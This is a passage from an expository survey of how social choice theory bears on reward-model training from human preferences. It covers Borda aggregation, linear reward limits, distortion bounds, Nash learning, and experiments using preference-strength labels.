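Weighting departs from Maskin's rule. It violates MIIA because it depends on which options lie between x and y as well as how many, and it violates neutrality because it treats responses differently according to their position in the space. With fixed weights, it still satisfies Maskin's weaker 2020 condition, which lets the identity of those options matter. That condition looks like the better choice for texts that a developer can compare.

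### A few comparisons instead of a ranking

An annotator who judges a handful of pairs never sees most of the responses. This need not affect the Borda order, which can be computed from pairwise shares if the people who judge each pair are representative of everyone. It is a bigger problem for interpreting rank gaps as intensity, because a rank gap is defined within one person's ranking, and a single comparison doesn't show how that person ranks three options.

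If half of a group chooses x over y, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or the group may be split into two camps with strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two studies of linear models found that one comparison per person cannot separate these cases. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of annotator exist and in what proportions, because the second comparison shows which opinions occur together in the same person. A developer who wants evidence about intensity may therefore gain more from asking each annotator a second question than from recruiting more annotators to answer one each.

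*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) mentions another solution, which is to fit a small model to each annotator's choices and use it to fill in the rest of that annotator's ranking. But such a model can produce only some rankings, so the rule no longer receives the unrestricted range of inputs that Maskin's theorem assumes. The filled-in parts of each ranking are also predictions, and their accuracy depends on the model.

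Annotators also contribute unequal numbers of judgements. Suppose 60 people prefer x to y and 40 prefer y to x, but each of the 40 judges the pair twice while each of the 60 judges it once. The pooled data then favour y by 80 choices to 60. Pooling thus gives a Borda rule with unequal voter weights, which violates anonymity. The developer can correct this by dividing the weight of each person's judgements by the number they made. Reweighting can't correct it if prolific annotators also judge different prompts from everyone else, because the data don't show what the others would have said about those prompts.

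### Scores that depend on shared features

The theorem that standard training follows Borda order assumes that each response can receive any score. A real reward model converts a response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from those. In the simplest version, which Ge and colleagues call linear social choice, the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every response. This corresponds to keeping a trained language model unchanged and training only a final layer that produces the score.

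A reward model's features limit which rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from 2 down to 0, and a negative weight reverses the order. The other four strict rankings, including both that put the middle response first, are impossible. If the Borda order is one of those four, the model cannot reproduce it.

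Ge and colleagues ask whether training at least respects clear agreement. They test two conditions, unanimity (the Pareto principle) and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires that if the majority's head-to-head preferences form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, then training must produce it. They prove that standard training can violate both conditions, as can training with a broad class of other convex losses, in which each further increase in an error adds at least as much to the loss as the one before. This holds even if every annotator ranks all the responses and some set of weights can produce each annotator's own ranking.

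The majority result is expected, since the Borda rule can also go against a majority. But the rule never goes against a unanimous preference, so the failure of unanimity comes from the restriction on scores.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) simplifies the construction to four responses. In the following example of that kind, two thirds of annotators give the first and second features weights of 1 and 3, and the other third give them weights of −1 and 0.

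| Response | Features | Value to the two thirds | Value to the other third | Score after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.860 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.542 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers d to c, yet the reward model scores c higher. The fitted weights are about 0.318 and 0.225, and d would score higher only if the second weight were more than twice the first. The other five pairs, on which the annotators disagree, almost completely determine the weights because their features differ by about one or two units, while those of c and d differ by hundredths of a unit. The fit also violates majority consistency, because weights of 1 and 3 would have given the majority's ranking of a, b, d, c.

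Hollender and Kraiczy compare the size of the weights to a limited budget. Large weights would produce large gaps between scores, which would make the loss very high on judgements from anyone who disagreed. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that are most frequent or involve the largest differences in features have the most influence over how training uses this budget.

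In this example, c and d are almost identical and their scores differ by only 0.004, so the reversal would have little effect on a chatbot. The proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on a pair of near-copies. It shows that unanimity can be violated, but not that violations are common or serious.

Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence of how often reward models reverse majority preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of debate. They fitted one linear reward model to 500 topics at a time, using 768 features for each statement. Standard training reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences. Their own method, described below, reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. Borda would also overrule some majorities, so someone who wants intensity to count would not consider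 all of the 22.71% errors. But Borda would never reverse a unanimous preference, so the same argument cannot justify those reversals. Unanimity is much easier to reach in a group of five than in a large population.

### Can training restore unanimity?

One possible repair is to count only the majority's choice on each pair before training. Ge and colleagues show that this guarantees majority consistency. However, when scores must be linear, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity, because such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a bare majority.

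They then design a rule that satisfies both conditions and fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, among those that some set of weights could put there without disturbing the places already filled or reversing any unanimous preference. This is the Copeland rule adapted to linear scores, so it ignores preference intensity. A developer could instead fill the places in Borda order, but Maskin's theorem would not cover the result, because features would still rule out some collective rankings.

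Nasipuri and colleagues allow each response a small adjustment to its linear score and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies unanimity and, where there are no cycles, every majority preference. A solution always exists. But each adjustment belongs to a particular response in the training data, so it cannot be applied to new ones. Their second method therefore also penalises mistakes that the linear part makes on its own, and the developer uses only that part. This second method reduced reversals on the Habermas Machine data, but the reported percentages concern the preferences used to fit the weights, so they do not show how well the method would predict preferences about new statements. The method also ignores intensity, because it is designed to follow the majority wherever possible.

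Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible scoring function is not enough in general. Both conditions can still fail if scores are polynomials of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer, at any fixed width of at least two and with suitable limits on the size of their parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same applies to larger networks of fixed size, including transformers, the type of network used in language models. These results show that some data will cause a failure under any such limit on flexibility, but not that a large reward model would often fail on ordinary data.

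Hollender and Kraiczy have more success changing the data. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length in feature space. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a linear reward model trained with the usual loss respects every unanimous preference. Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons or different weights for existing ones. Majority consistency can still fail, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. If two camps hold opposite views, majority consistency makes the reward model switch entirely from one camp's view to the other's as a camp grows from 49% to 51%, and a developer may prefer a gradual change.

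*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides the avoidable part of the training loss into one component from information lost when features make different responses look alike, and another from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores. Richer features reduce the first component but can increase the second, because they expose preference cycles that coarser features hid.

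For example, suppose two thirds of choices favour x over y, two thirds favour y over z, and two thirds favour z over x. If the features make x and z look identical, the model must predict an even split between them. Even if the features distinguish all three, no scores can fit the cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score in both cases, so the total loss is the same although its cause differs.

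The paper reports experiments in which an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest loss. The likely reason is limited data or a restricted scoring function. Cycles alone can't explain the result, because if the score can be any function of the features, a model can ignore extra features and do at least as well as before. Still, better features will not remove a genuine cycle in annotators' preferences.

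### One reward model for many prompts

Each prompt is in effect a separate election, with its own options and often its own annotators. Ge and colleagues formally treat each prompt-response pair as an option in one large election. A complete ranking would then require people to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good proof, but in ordinary training data, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

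Each prompt is a separate election, but the reward model uses the same parameters for all of them, so votes on one prompt can affect the result on another. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, and annotators compare a short response with a long one on each prompt. On factual questions, 80% prefer the short response. On requests for stories, 70% prefer the long one. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each kind, the long response wins 45% of them overall, so the reward model scores short responses higher on every prompt, including requests for stories, where any rule that satisfies May's axioms would choose the long response.

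A real reward model can easily distinguish a factual question from a request for a story, but the same problem can arise whenever its features miss a difference between prompts that matters to annotators. Borda doesn't prevent this, because with two responses per prompt it is majority rule. A developer also couldn't avoid the problem by treating every prompt independently, since a reward model can score a new prompt only by using what it has learned from others.

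Halpern and colleagues say reward models must generalise in three ways: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. Maskin's axioms cover none of these, because his theorem assumes that every option and every voter is already present. Hollender and Kraiczy extend one axiom to pairs outside the training data. In their setting with evenly spread comparisons, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences on those pairs too. This covers new responses, and also new prompts if the features relate to people's preferences in the same way on every prompt. It does not cover users whose views differ from those of the annotators.

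Having many prompts makes Maskin's argument more suitable in one respect. A developer, like Maskin's society, chooses a method before seeing most of the prompts and responses it will affect, so it is reasonable to aim for a rule that does well on average. But a developer can also learn from large collections of earlier prompts, responses and judgements how often near-duplicates occur or how people's utilities tend to be spaced.

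### From a ranking to a language model

A social welfare function ranks the options. Maskin notes that Arrow saw this ranking as a contingency plan, in which society moves to its second choice if the first proves impossible. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the second choice is nearly as good as the first or far worse. A language model instead gives each response a probability, which depends on the gaps between the responses' scores.

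The usual training objective makes this dependence explicit. For one prompt, let π₀(x) be the original model's probability of giving response x, and π(x) the new model's. Training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x) under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and a larger β weakens this penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) under π.

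To find the best π, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from y to x. For each unit moved, the average score rises by r(x) − r(y), and the penalty rises by

(1/β) × [log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

At the optimum, these two changes must be equal, since otherwise moving probability in one direction or the other would improve the objective. Rearranging gives

π(x)/π(y) = π₀(x)/π₀(y) × exp(β(r(x) − r(y)))

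A ranking determines only whether the last factor is above or below 1. How far the factor is from 1 depends on the size of the gap between the scores, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

In Maskin's scenario 3, where 45 people rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z, the Borda order is x, y, z. Several sets of scores give that order. The table shows the final probabilities that three of them produce if the responses start equally likely and β is 5.

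| Scores used as rewards | x | y | z | Final probabilities of x, y and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the others | 0.725 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 67%, 28%, 5% |
| Average Borda points | 2.45 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 85%, 15%, 1% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry scores | 0.53 | 0 | −0.99 | 93%, 7%, under 0.1% |

All three rows preserve the Borda order, yet y's probability is four times as high in the first row as in the last. For the 55% of annotators who prefer y to x, the choice of scale matters at least as much as the order. The first two rows use the same information, because awarding one point for each place only doubles the gaps between win rates. The axioms do not determine which scale to use.

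The developer could avoid choosing a scale by making β so large that the model almost always gives the top response. The ranking would then be enough, but the model would drift as far as possible from the original, and the penalty would no longer protect against errors in the reward model. With a moderate β, the scores must have a cardinal meaning. Borda points have one only if equal steps in rank represent equal steps in value, which Maskin's theorem does not establish.

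The reward scale also affects how the model treats different prompts, because β is normally the same for all of them. Training changes the model's behaviour most on prompts with large score gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, those gaps reflect how much annotators agree, not how much is at stake. Comparing the stakes across prompts would require another kind of data, such as sums of money.

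## How much average satisfaction is lost when only choices are recorded

Siththaranjan and colleagues invented a case to show how training on choices can reduce average utility. A company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, using its customers' choices between responses. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, and poorer students miss advice that affects whether they can afford college.

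Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit each for 80% of students, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 10 units each for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But with only two responses to compare, the Borda rule is majority rule, so the response without the grant wins by 80% to 20%.

Other responses could change the result, depending on where students rank them. If the poorer students ranked four other responses between these two and the richer students ranked none there, the grant would lead by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points. If the poorer students ranked only three there, the two would tie.

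### Utilities turned into percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda score of a response is the average, over everyone, of its percentile in each person's preferences. The percentile replaces the person's utility for the response with the share of responses that the person likes less, counting the response itself and any ties as half. The two are equal because a response's percentile for one person is also its win rate in that person's comparisons.

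If someone values three responses at 10, 3 and 2, the responses' percentiles are 83, 50 and 17, and the favourite's would still be 83 if its value were 1,000. Converting utilities to percentiles preserves the relative sizes of a person's preferences when their utilities are spread evenly over a range, because percentiles then rise in proportion to utility. If the utilities follow a bell curve, the conversion shrinks differences at the extremes. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises a response from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but the next standard deviation adds only 14 points and the one after that only two.

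Because of this compression, Borda can choose a worse option than a rule that ignores intensity. The following example comes from the same paper, with the options relabelled.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

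Response x has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but Borda puts y first. The 60% would gain 7 units from having x instead of y but rank x just one place above y, while the 30% would lose only 3 units but rank x two places below y.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda order and average-utility order always agree if people's deviations from each response's average utility behave like independent draws from the same distribution for every response, provided that the distribution makes close contests possible, as uniform and normal distributions do. The response with the higher average then has the same spread of utilities as its rival, only shifted upwards, so it wins more often.

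Lapses of attention may fit this description, but clashes of values often do not. In the Pell Grant example, the response that mentions the grant has deviations of −2.2 for the majority and +8.8 for the minority. The other response has none if we set its value at 0 for everyone. Independence also fails if people who dislike one long answer tend to dislike other long answers. The two orders may still agree, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

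### Why more data cannot recover the average

A better method of fitting scores would not solve the problem in general. Suppose response x is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value y at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. If people always choose the response they prefer, both populations split evenly between x and y. But y is better than x on average in the first population and worse in the second. A deterministic method that uses only the choices must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong, however many annotators there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no deterministic method based only on comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

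Inconsistent choices reveal a little more about how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose each student follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities. Those who lose 1 unit from hearing about the grant will still choose that response 27% of the time, while those who gain 10 units will choose it almost every time. Overall, 41.5% of choices favour the grant, compared with 20% if students always chose the response they preferred. The increase comes from the majority's relatively weak preference.

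The 41.5% share still does not identify average satisfaction. If every student lost 0.34 units from hearing about the grant, 41.5% of choices would also favour hearing about it. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ambiguity arises whenever the curve linking utility gaps to choice probabilities is not a straight line. Once someone is almost certain to choose a response, making it more valuable to them barely changes the data.

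Developers can avoid the problem by collecting more information from each person. If one annotator judged the same pair many times, how often they chose each response would show how strong their preference was. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to choose. And if annotators could report their utilities accurately on a common scale, fitting scores by least squares would recover the average exactly, because the mean minimises the sum of squared errors.

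Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that developers should always want this. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose 1% of users would gain 200 units from a response that costs everyone else 1 unit. That response raises average utility by about one unit, whether the 1% have an urgent need or a fanatical dislike of some other group. Converting utilities to percentiles limits how much any one person can affect the result, which protects other people from fanatics but also hurts the poorer students in the Pell Grant example.

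### The worst possible loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. They use a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

A distortion of 2 means people get half the average satisfaction they could have had. A method's overall distortion is its worst distortion across all possible populations, given unlimited data.

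In their model, each person i assigns every response a utility uᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses according to

P(person i prefers x to y) = σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

where σ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model and β measures how consistently people's choices follow their utilities. This β is unrelated to the β of earlier sections, which measured how hard training pushes towards high scores. With β = 1, someone choosing between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. With β = 4.6 the figure is 99%.

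Without this randomness, Borda's distortion is infinite. Suppose half the people rank four responses y, x, w, z and the other half rank them z, x, w, y. With three points for first place and none for last, x wins with an average of 2, while y and z get 1.5 and w gets 1. But if everyone values their first choice at 1 and the other three at 0, x is worth 0 to everyone, while y or z would give an average of 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry, people choose at random between responses they value equally, such as x and w. With β = 4.6, y and z then each win 66% of their comparisons with the other responses and x and w each win 34%, so Borda picks y or z.

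Some loss remains whatever the method. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Their proof resembles the Pell Grant example. Let β be 4.6, and suppose that 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority choose the special response 99% of the time, the majority choose against it 61% of the time, and the two effects cancel. Every pair of responses then splits evenly, so the data do not show which response is special. Its average utility is 0.19, against 0.08 for any other, so a method that has to guess will usually deliver less than half of what was possible.

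The factor of β/2 comes from the shape of the curve. When a person is nearly indifferent, the probability of choosing a response changes by β/4 per unit of utility. The strongest possible preference, a full unit, raises that probability from 50% to at most 100%, a change of 1/2 per unit. Mild preferences can therefore have up to β/2 times as much effect on the data, per unit of utility, as strong ones.

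If each person makes two or more comparisons, a sufficiently elaborate method might find the special response from the pattern of each person's choices. But the limit still applies to Borda and any other rule that gives at most an equal share of probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the unavoidable distortion, a bound that grows like β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) nearly closes this gap with an upper bound of twice the unavoidable distortion, or about β. The table uses the lower of the two upper bounds, which is the newer one once β exceeds about 3.8.

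| β | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

So Borda's worst-case distortion is at most about twice what is unavoidable for any method based on single comparisons. The guarantees in the table also weaken as people become more consistent, because consistent choices show which response someone prefers but not by how much.

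### When the model must stay near the original

These bounds for Borda assume that training can make the language model always give the highest-scoring response. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the model must instead stay close to the original, or reference, model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β.

Their proof uses a construction like this one, with β = 10.

| Response | Value to 4,999 people in 5,000 | Value to the other person | Average utility |
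|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Suppose z appears in the comparison data 30,000 times as often as x or y. The scores of x and y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat z. Both nearly always lose, but y wins 0.025% of comparisons and x only 0.022%, because the few people who like y almost always choose it. Training therefore scores y above x. This matters only if the model can't simply give z, which has the highest score. Suppose the reference model hardly ever produces z and produces x and y equally often. A model that has to stay close to it can only choose between x and y, and training pushes it towards y. People then get about one five-hundredth of the average utility that x would have given them.

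The loss can be larger if the developer selects the two responses in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently. Gölz and colleagues show that no function of β then bounds the distortion. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes on language models, because it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

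The exponential example requires comparison data very different from what the reference model produces, and Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study standard training with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model. If the frequencies match, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

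This greatly weakens the case against standard training for developers who collect comparisons of the reference model's own responses, but developers who reuse comparisons of another model's responses have more reason to worry.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach uses a maximal lottery instead of scores. A lottery assigns each response a probability of being given. Suppose two lotteries each produce a response, and a random person chooses between the two responses. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average in this contest.

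Finding the maximal lottery is like finding the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always gives that response. If there is a cycle, it picks among the responses at random, with probabilities that depend on the margins of victory. For example, suppose x beats y with 60% of the vote, y beats z with 70%, and z beats x with 55%. The margins are 20, 40 and 10 points, and the lottery gives x with probability 4/7, y with probability 1/7 and z with probability 2/7. Against an opponent who always gives x, it gains 10 points when it gives z and loses 20 when it gives y, but it gives z twice as often as y, so it breaks even on average. The same is true against an opponent who always gives y or always gives z.

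*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that language models should follow the maximal lotteries rule. It argues that a response with majority support should win, and that when majority preferences form a cycle, a mixture of responses represents the disagreement better than an arbitrary winner. In the paper's colour example, blue wins whether or not green is available. The rule needs only pairwise choices, which developers already collect. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

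Listing every possible response would be impractical, so developers can approximate a maximal lottery through Nash learning from human feedback. They train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that would be preferred at least half the time over any other language model's, often by comparing its responses with those from versions of itself. A penalty for differing from the reference model can apply to both models being compared.

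Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion in their model, about β/2. This holds for any reference model, any limit on drift and any way of sampling pairs. The trained model at least ties with every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. The proof converts this result from win rates into utilities, which introduces the factor of β/2 once. The Borda winner has a weaker guarantee because it only has to do well against the pool of responses and may lose to the best one in a direct comparison.

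Nash learning is built on majority votes, yet it gives a better guarantee of average utility than Borda does. The guarantee depends on people's choices being random, so that the size of a majority reflects intensity to some extent. Even then, Nash learning would leave out the Pell Grant, since only 41.5% of choices favour mentioning it. In Maskin's scenario 3, where 45 people rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z, a maximal lottery always gives y. If each person's first, second and third choices are worth 10, 5 and 0 to them, y has an average utility of 5.5, while Borda's choice, x, has 7.25.

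### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case bound helps a developer guard against unanticipated populations, but it does not show how much a method usually loses or which of two methods usually does better. Worst-case and typical performance can differ sharply. In the classic setting without random choices, the deterministic rule with the best worst-case distortion is plurality, which ignores everything below first place. Gölz and colleagues note that social choice theorists widely disregard this rule.

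Borda does much better on average than in the worst case. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews earlier work on average utility. Weber showed that if utilities are independent draws spread evenly over a range, Borda maximises average utility as the electorate grows. Apesteguia and colleagues found that Borda's points give the highest expected average utility of any scoring rule. In experiments where people preferred options closer to their own position in a space, Borda typically produced much higher average utility than other rules. These results depend on how the researchers generated utilities, and their assumptions can miss lopsided preferences like those in the Pell Grant example.

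In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used actual ratings to measure the loss from Nash learning. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison from each person in the training data. Choices always followed the ratings, so the theoretical bound was infinite, but the average distortion in the worst-affected of six overlapping groups was only 1.28. One of those groups was the whole population, so the average loss across everyone was no larger. The figure was 1.36 in a second test, which used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing different personas.

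However, little utility could be lost in the coffee test. Serving the four coffees at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, lower than Nash learning's, although Nash learning did better for the population as a whole. The two tests show that actual losses can be far below the bound, but neither included Borda or standard reward training, so they don't show which method loses less.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. In the example with the special response, the average utilities were 0.19 and 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. Moving everyone's utilities to a scale from 0.5 to 1 and doubling β would leave every choice the same, but the averages would become 0.59 and 0.54, a ratio of 1.1. Since ratings of responses seldom have a natural zero, a distortion of 2 has no fixed practical meaning.

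Measuring loss by average utility also assumes that intensity matters and that one person's unit of utility equals another's. Someone who believes that people are entitled to an equal vote would not count the majority's win in the Pell Grant example as a loss. A developer who already wants to maximise average utility can use distortion to compare methods, but distortion gives no reason to adopt that goal.

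People who want intensity to count may care about more than average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. One comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two responses this more egalitarian standard favours, because it can't distinguish indifference from polarisation.

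## Training experiments that use preference intensity

Intensity data can improve a reward model even when annotators never disagree. A model learns more from each comparison if the data shows whether one response is much better or only slightly better. Intensity can also show which prompts matter most. Maskin focuses on a different benefit, which is that intensity helps decide whose preference prevails when people disagree. Most training experiments have measured accuracy or quality on data with little conflict left in it, so their gains are weak evidence about fair aggregation.

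### Margins in Meta's reward models

Meta made an early large-scale attempt with the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators chose between two responses and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, a category that included "unsure". Meta collected over a million comparisons and subtracted a margin m, which depended on the mark, inside the standard loss:

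loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

With m = 1, the chosen response's score must lead by one point more than with m = 0 for the same loss. Stronger preferences get larger margins, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model and measured how often the model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons.

| Margins, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" | Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs | Accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs | Average accuracy |
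|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was about half a percentage point, and most of it came from pairs that the model already judged well. The margins, especially large ones, also pushed scores towards two separate clusters. Meta warned that this clustering could affect the reinforcement learning stage.

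A year later Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to diminishing improvements as the data grew. This suggests that the margin had mainly helped the model learn from limited data. If it had supplied information that choices can't reveal, such as the average utility of people who disagree, more choices should not have made it redundant. However, that kind of benefit might not have shown up in the model's accuracy at predicting choices.

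Margins can be set without human labels of preference strength. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) avoids the expense of those labels by adjusting each margin to the reward model's confidence, and reports better reward accuracy and better results in later training. A gain from margins therefore does not by itself show that human reports of intensity are useful.

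### NVIDIA's comparison of three losses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested several uses of strength labels on the same data. Three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses, marking one as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained. The NVIDIA team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them with the standard loss, with Meta's margin loss, and with a new "scaled" loss:

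loss = m × log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Setting m to 3 has the same effect as entering the judgement in the data three times.

The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two responses a higher score. The standard and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. A model trained to predict each response's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, scored 93.0. When the team used this model as the starting point for the other three, the standard loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. The best result therefore came from combining ratings with strength-weighted comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it.

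The advantage of the scaled loss is plausible but uncertain. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, scored several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Choosing the best result on the same benchmark used to compare the losses can exaggerate small differences.

The gain also largely disappeared when they trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO instead measures a response's reward by how much more likely training has made the language model to give it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge, models trained with the standard, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainties of about three points either way.

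### How the losses settle a disagreement

These losses can rank two responses in opposite orders when annotators disagree. Suppose seven annotators find x slightly better than y, while three find y much better than x. The table below shows the fitted gaps if "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 3. The last row uses squared error to fit the gap directly to the signed labels.

| Loss | r(x) − r(y) | Higher score |
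|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.85 | x |
| Margin | 1.31 | x |
| Scaled | −0.25 | y |
| Squared error | −0.20 | y |

The scaled loss favours y because three annotators with a weight of 3 each outweigh seven with a weight of 1 each. Squared error also favours y because the average label is (7 − 9)/10 = −0.2.

The margin loss increases the majority's lead, even though the minority feels more strongly. When the two scores are equal, the gradient on the gap from an annotator with margin m has size 1/(1 + exp(−m)). This is 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3, and it never exceeds 1. The seven annotators with margin 1 therefore contribute a total of 5.1, while the three with margin 3 contribute 2.9 in the opposite direction. With these margins, the minority must make up more than 43% of the annotators to outweigh the majority, compared with more than 25% under the scaled loss.

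The margin loss is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants a strong minority to be able to prevail. NVIDIA's experiment could not show this difference because its filtering removed the conflicts. The team used a scale from −3 to 3 without zero and kept the three most similar labels for each pair. They dropped a pair if those labels differed by more than two points or if their average rounded to zero. Labels that favour opposite responses are within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. A mix of three such labels averages −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the team dropped those pairs too. In every remaining pair, all three labels favoured the same response.

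This filtering improved the best model's RewardBench score. Restoring the pairs with widely spread labels reduced the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotator's label reduced it further, to 92.3. But each RewardBench task has one correct choice, so a model can score well by learning a consensus, and the score doesn't measure how well it balances conflicting preferences.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

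Whitfill and Slocum collected preference intensity to help a developer decide which prompts matter most. Their proof that comparisons alone cannot always identify the developer's preferred model uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model A responds better to the first prompt and model B to the second.

Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but still prefer different models. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model B. They would label every comparison identically, so a training method would receive the same data and choose the same model for both. That choice must be wrong for one of them, and collecting more comparisons of responses to the same prompt would not help.

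Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising for the developer's preference, not solving a social choice problem. The Borda rule would not help either, because the two developers would also submit identical rankings.

Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If w is that amount, the reward model minimises

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

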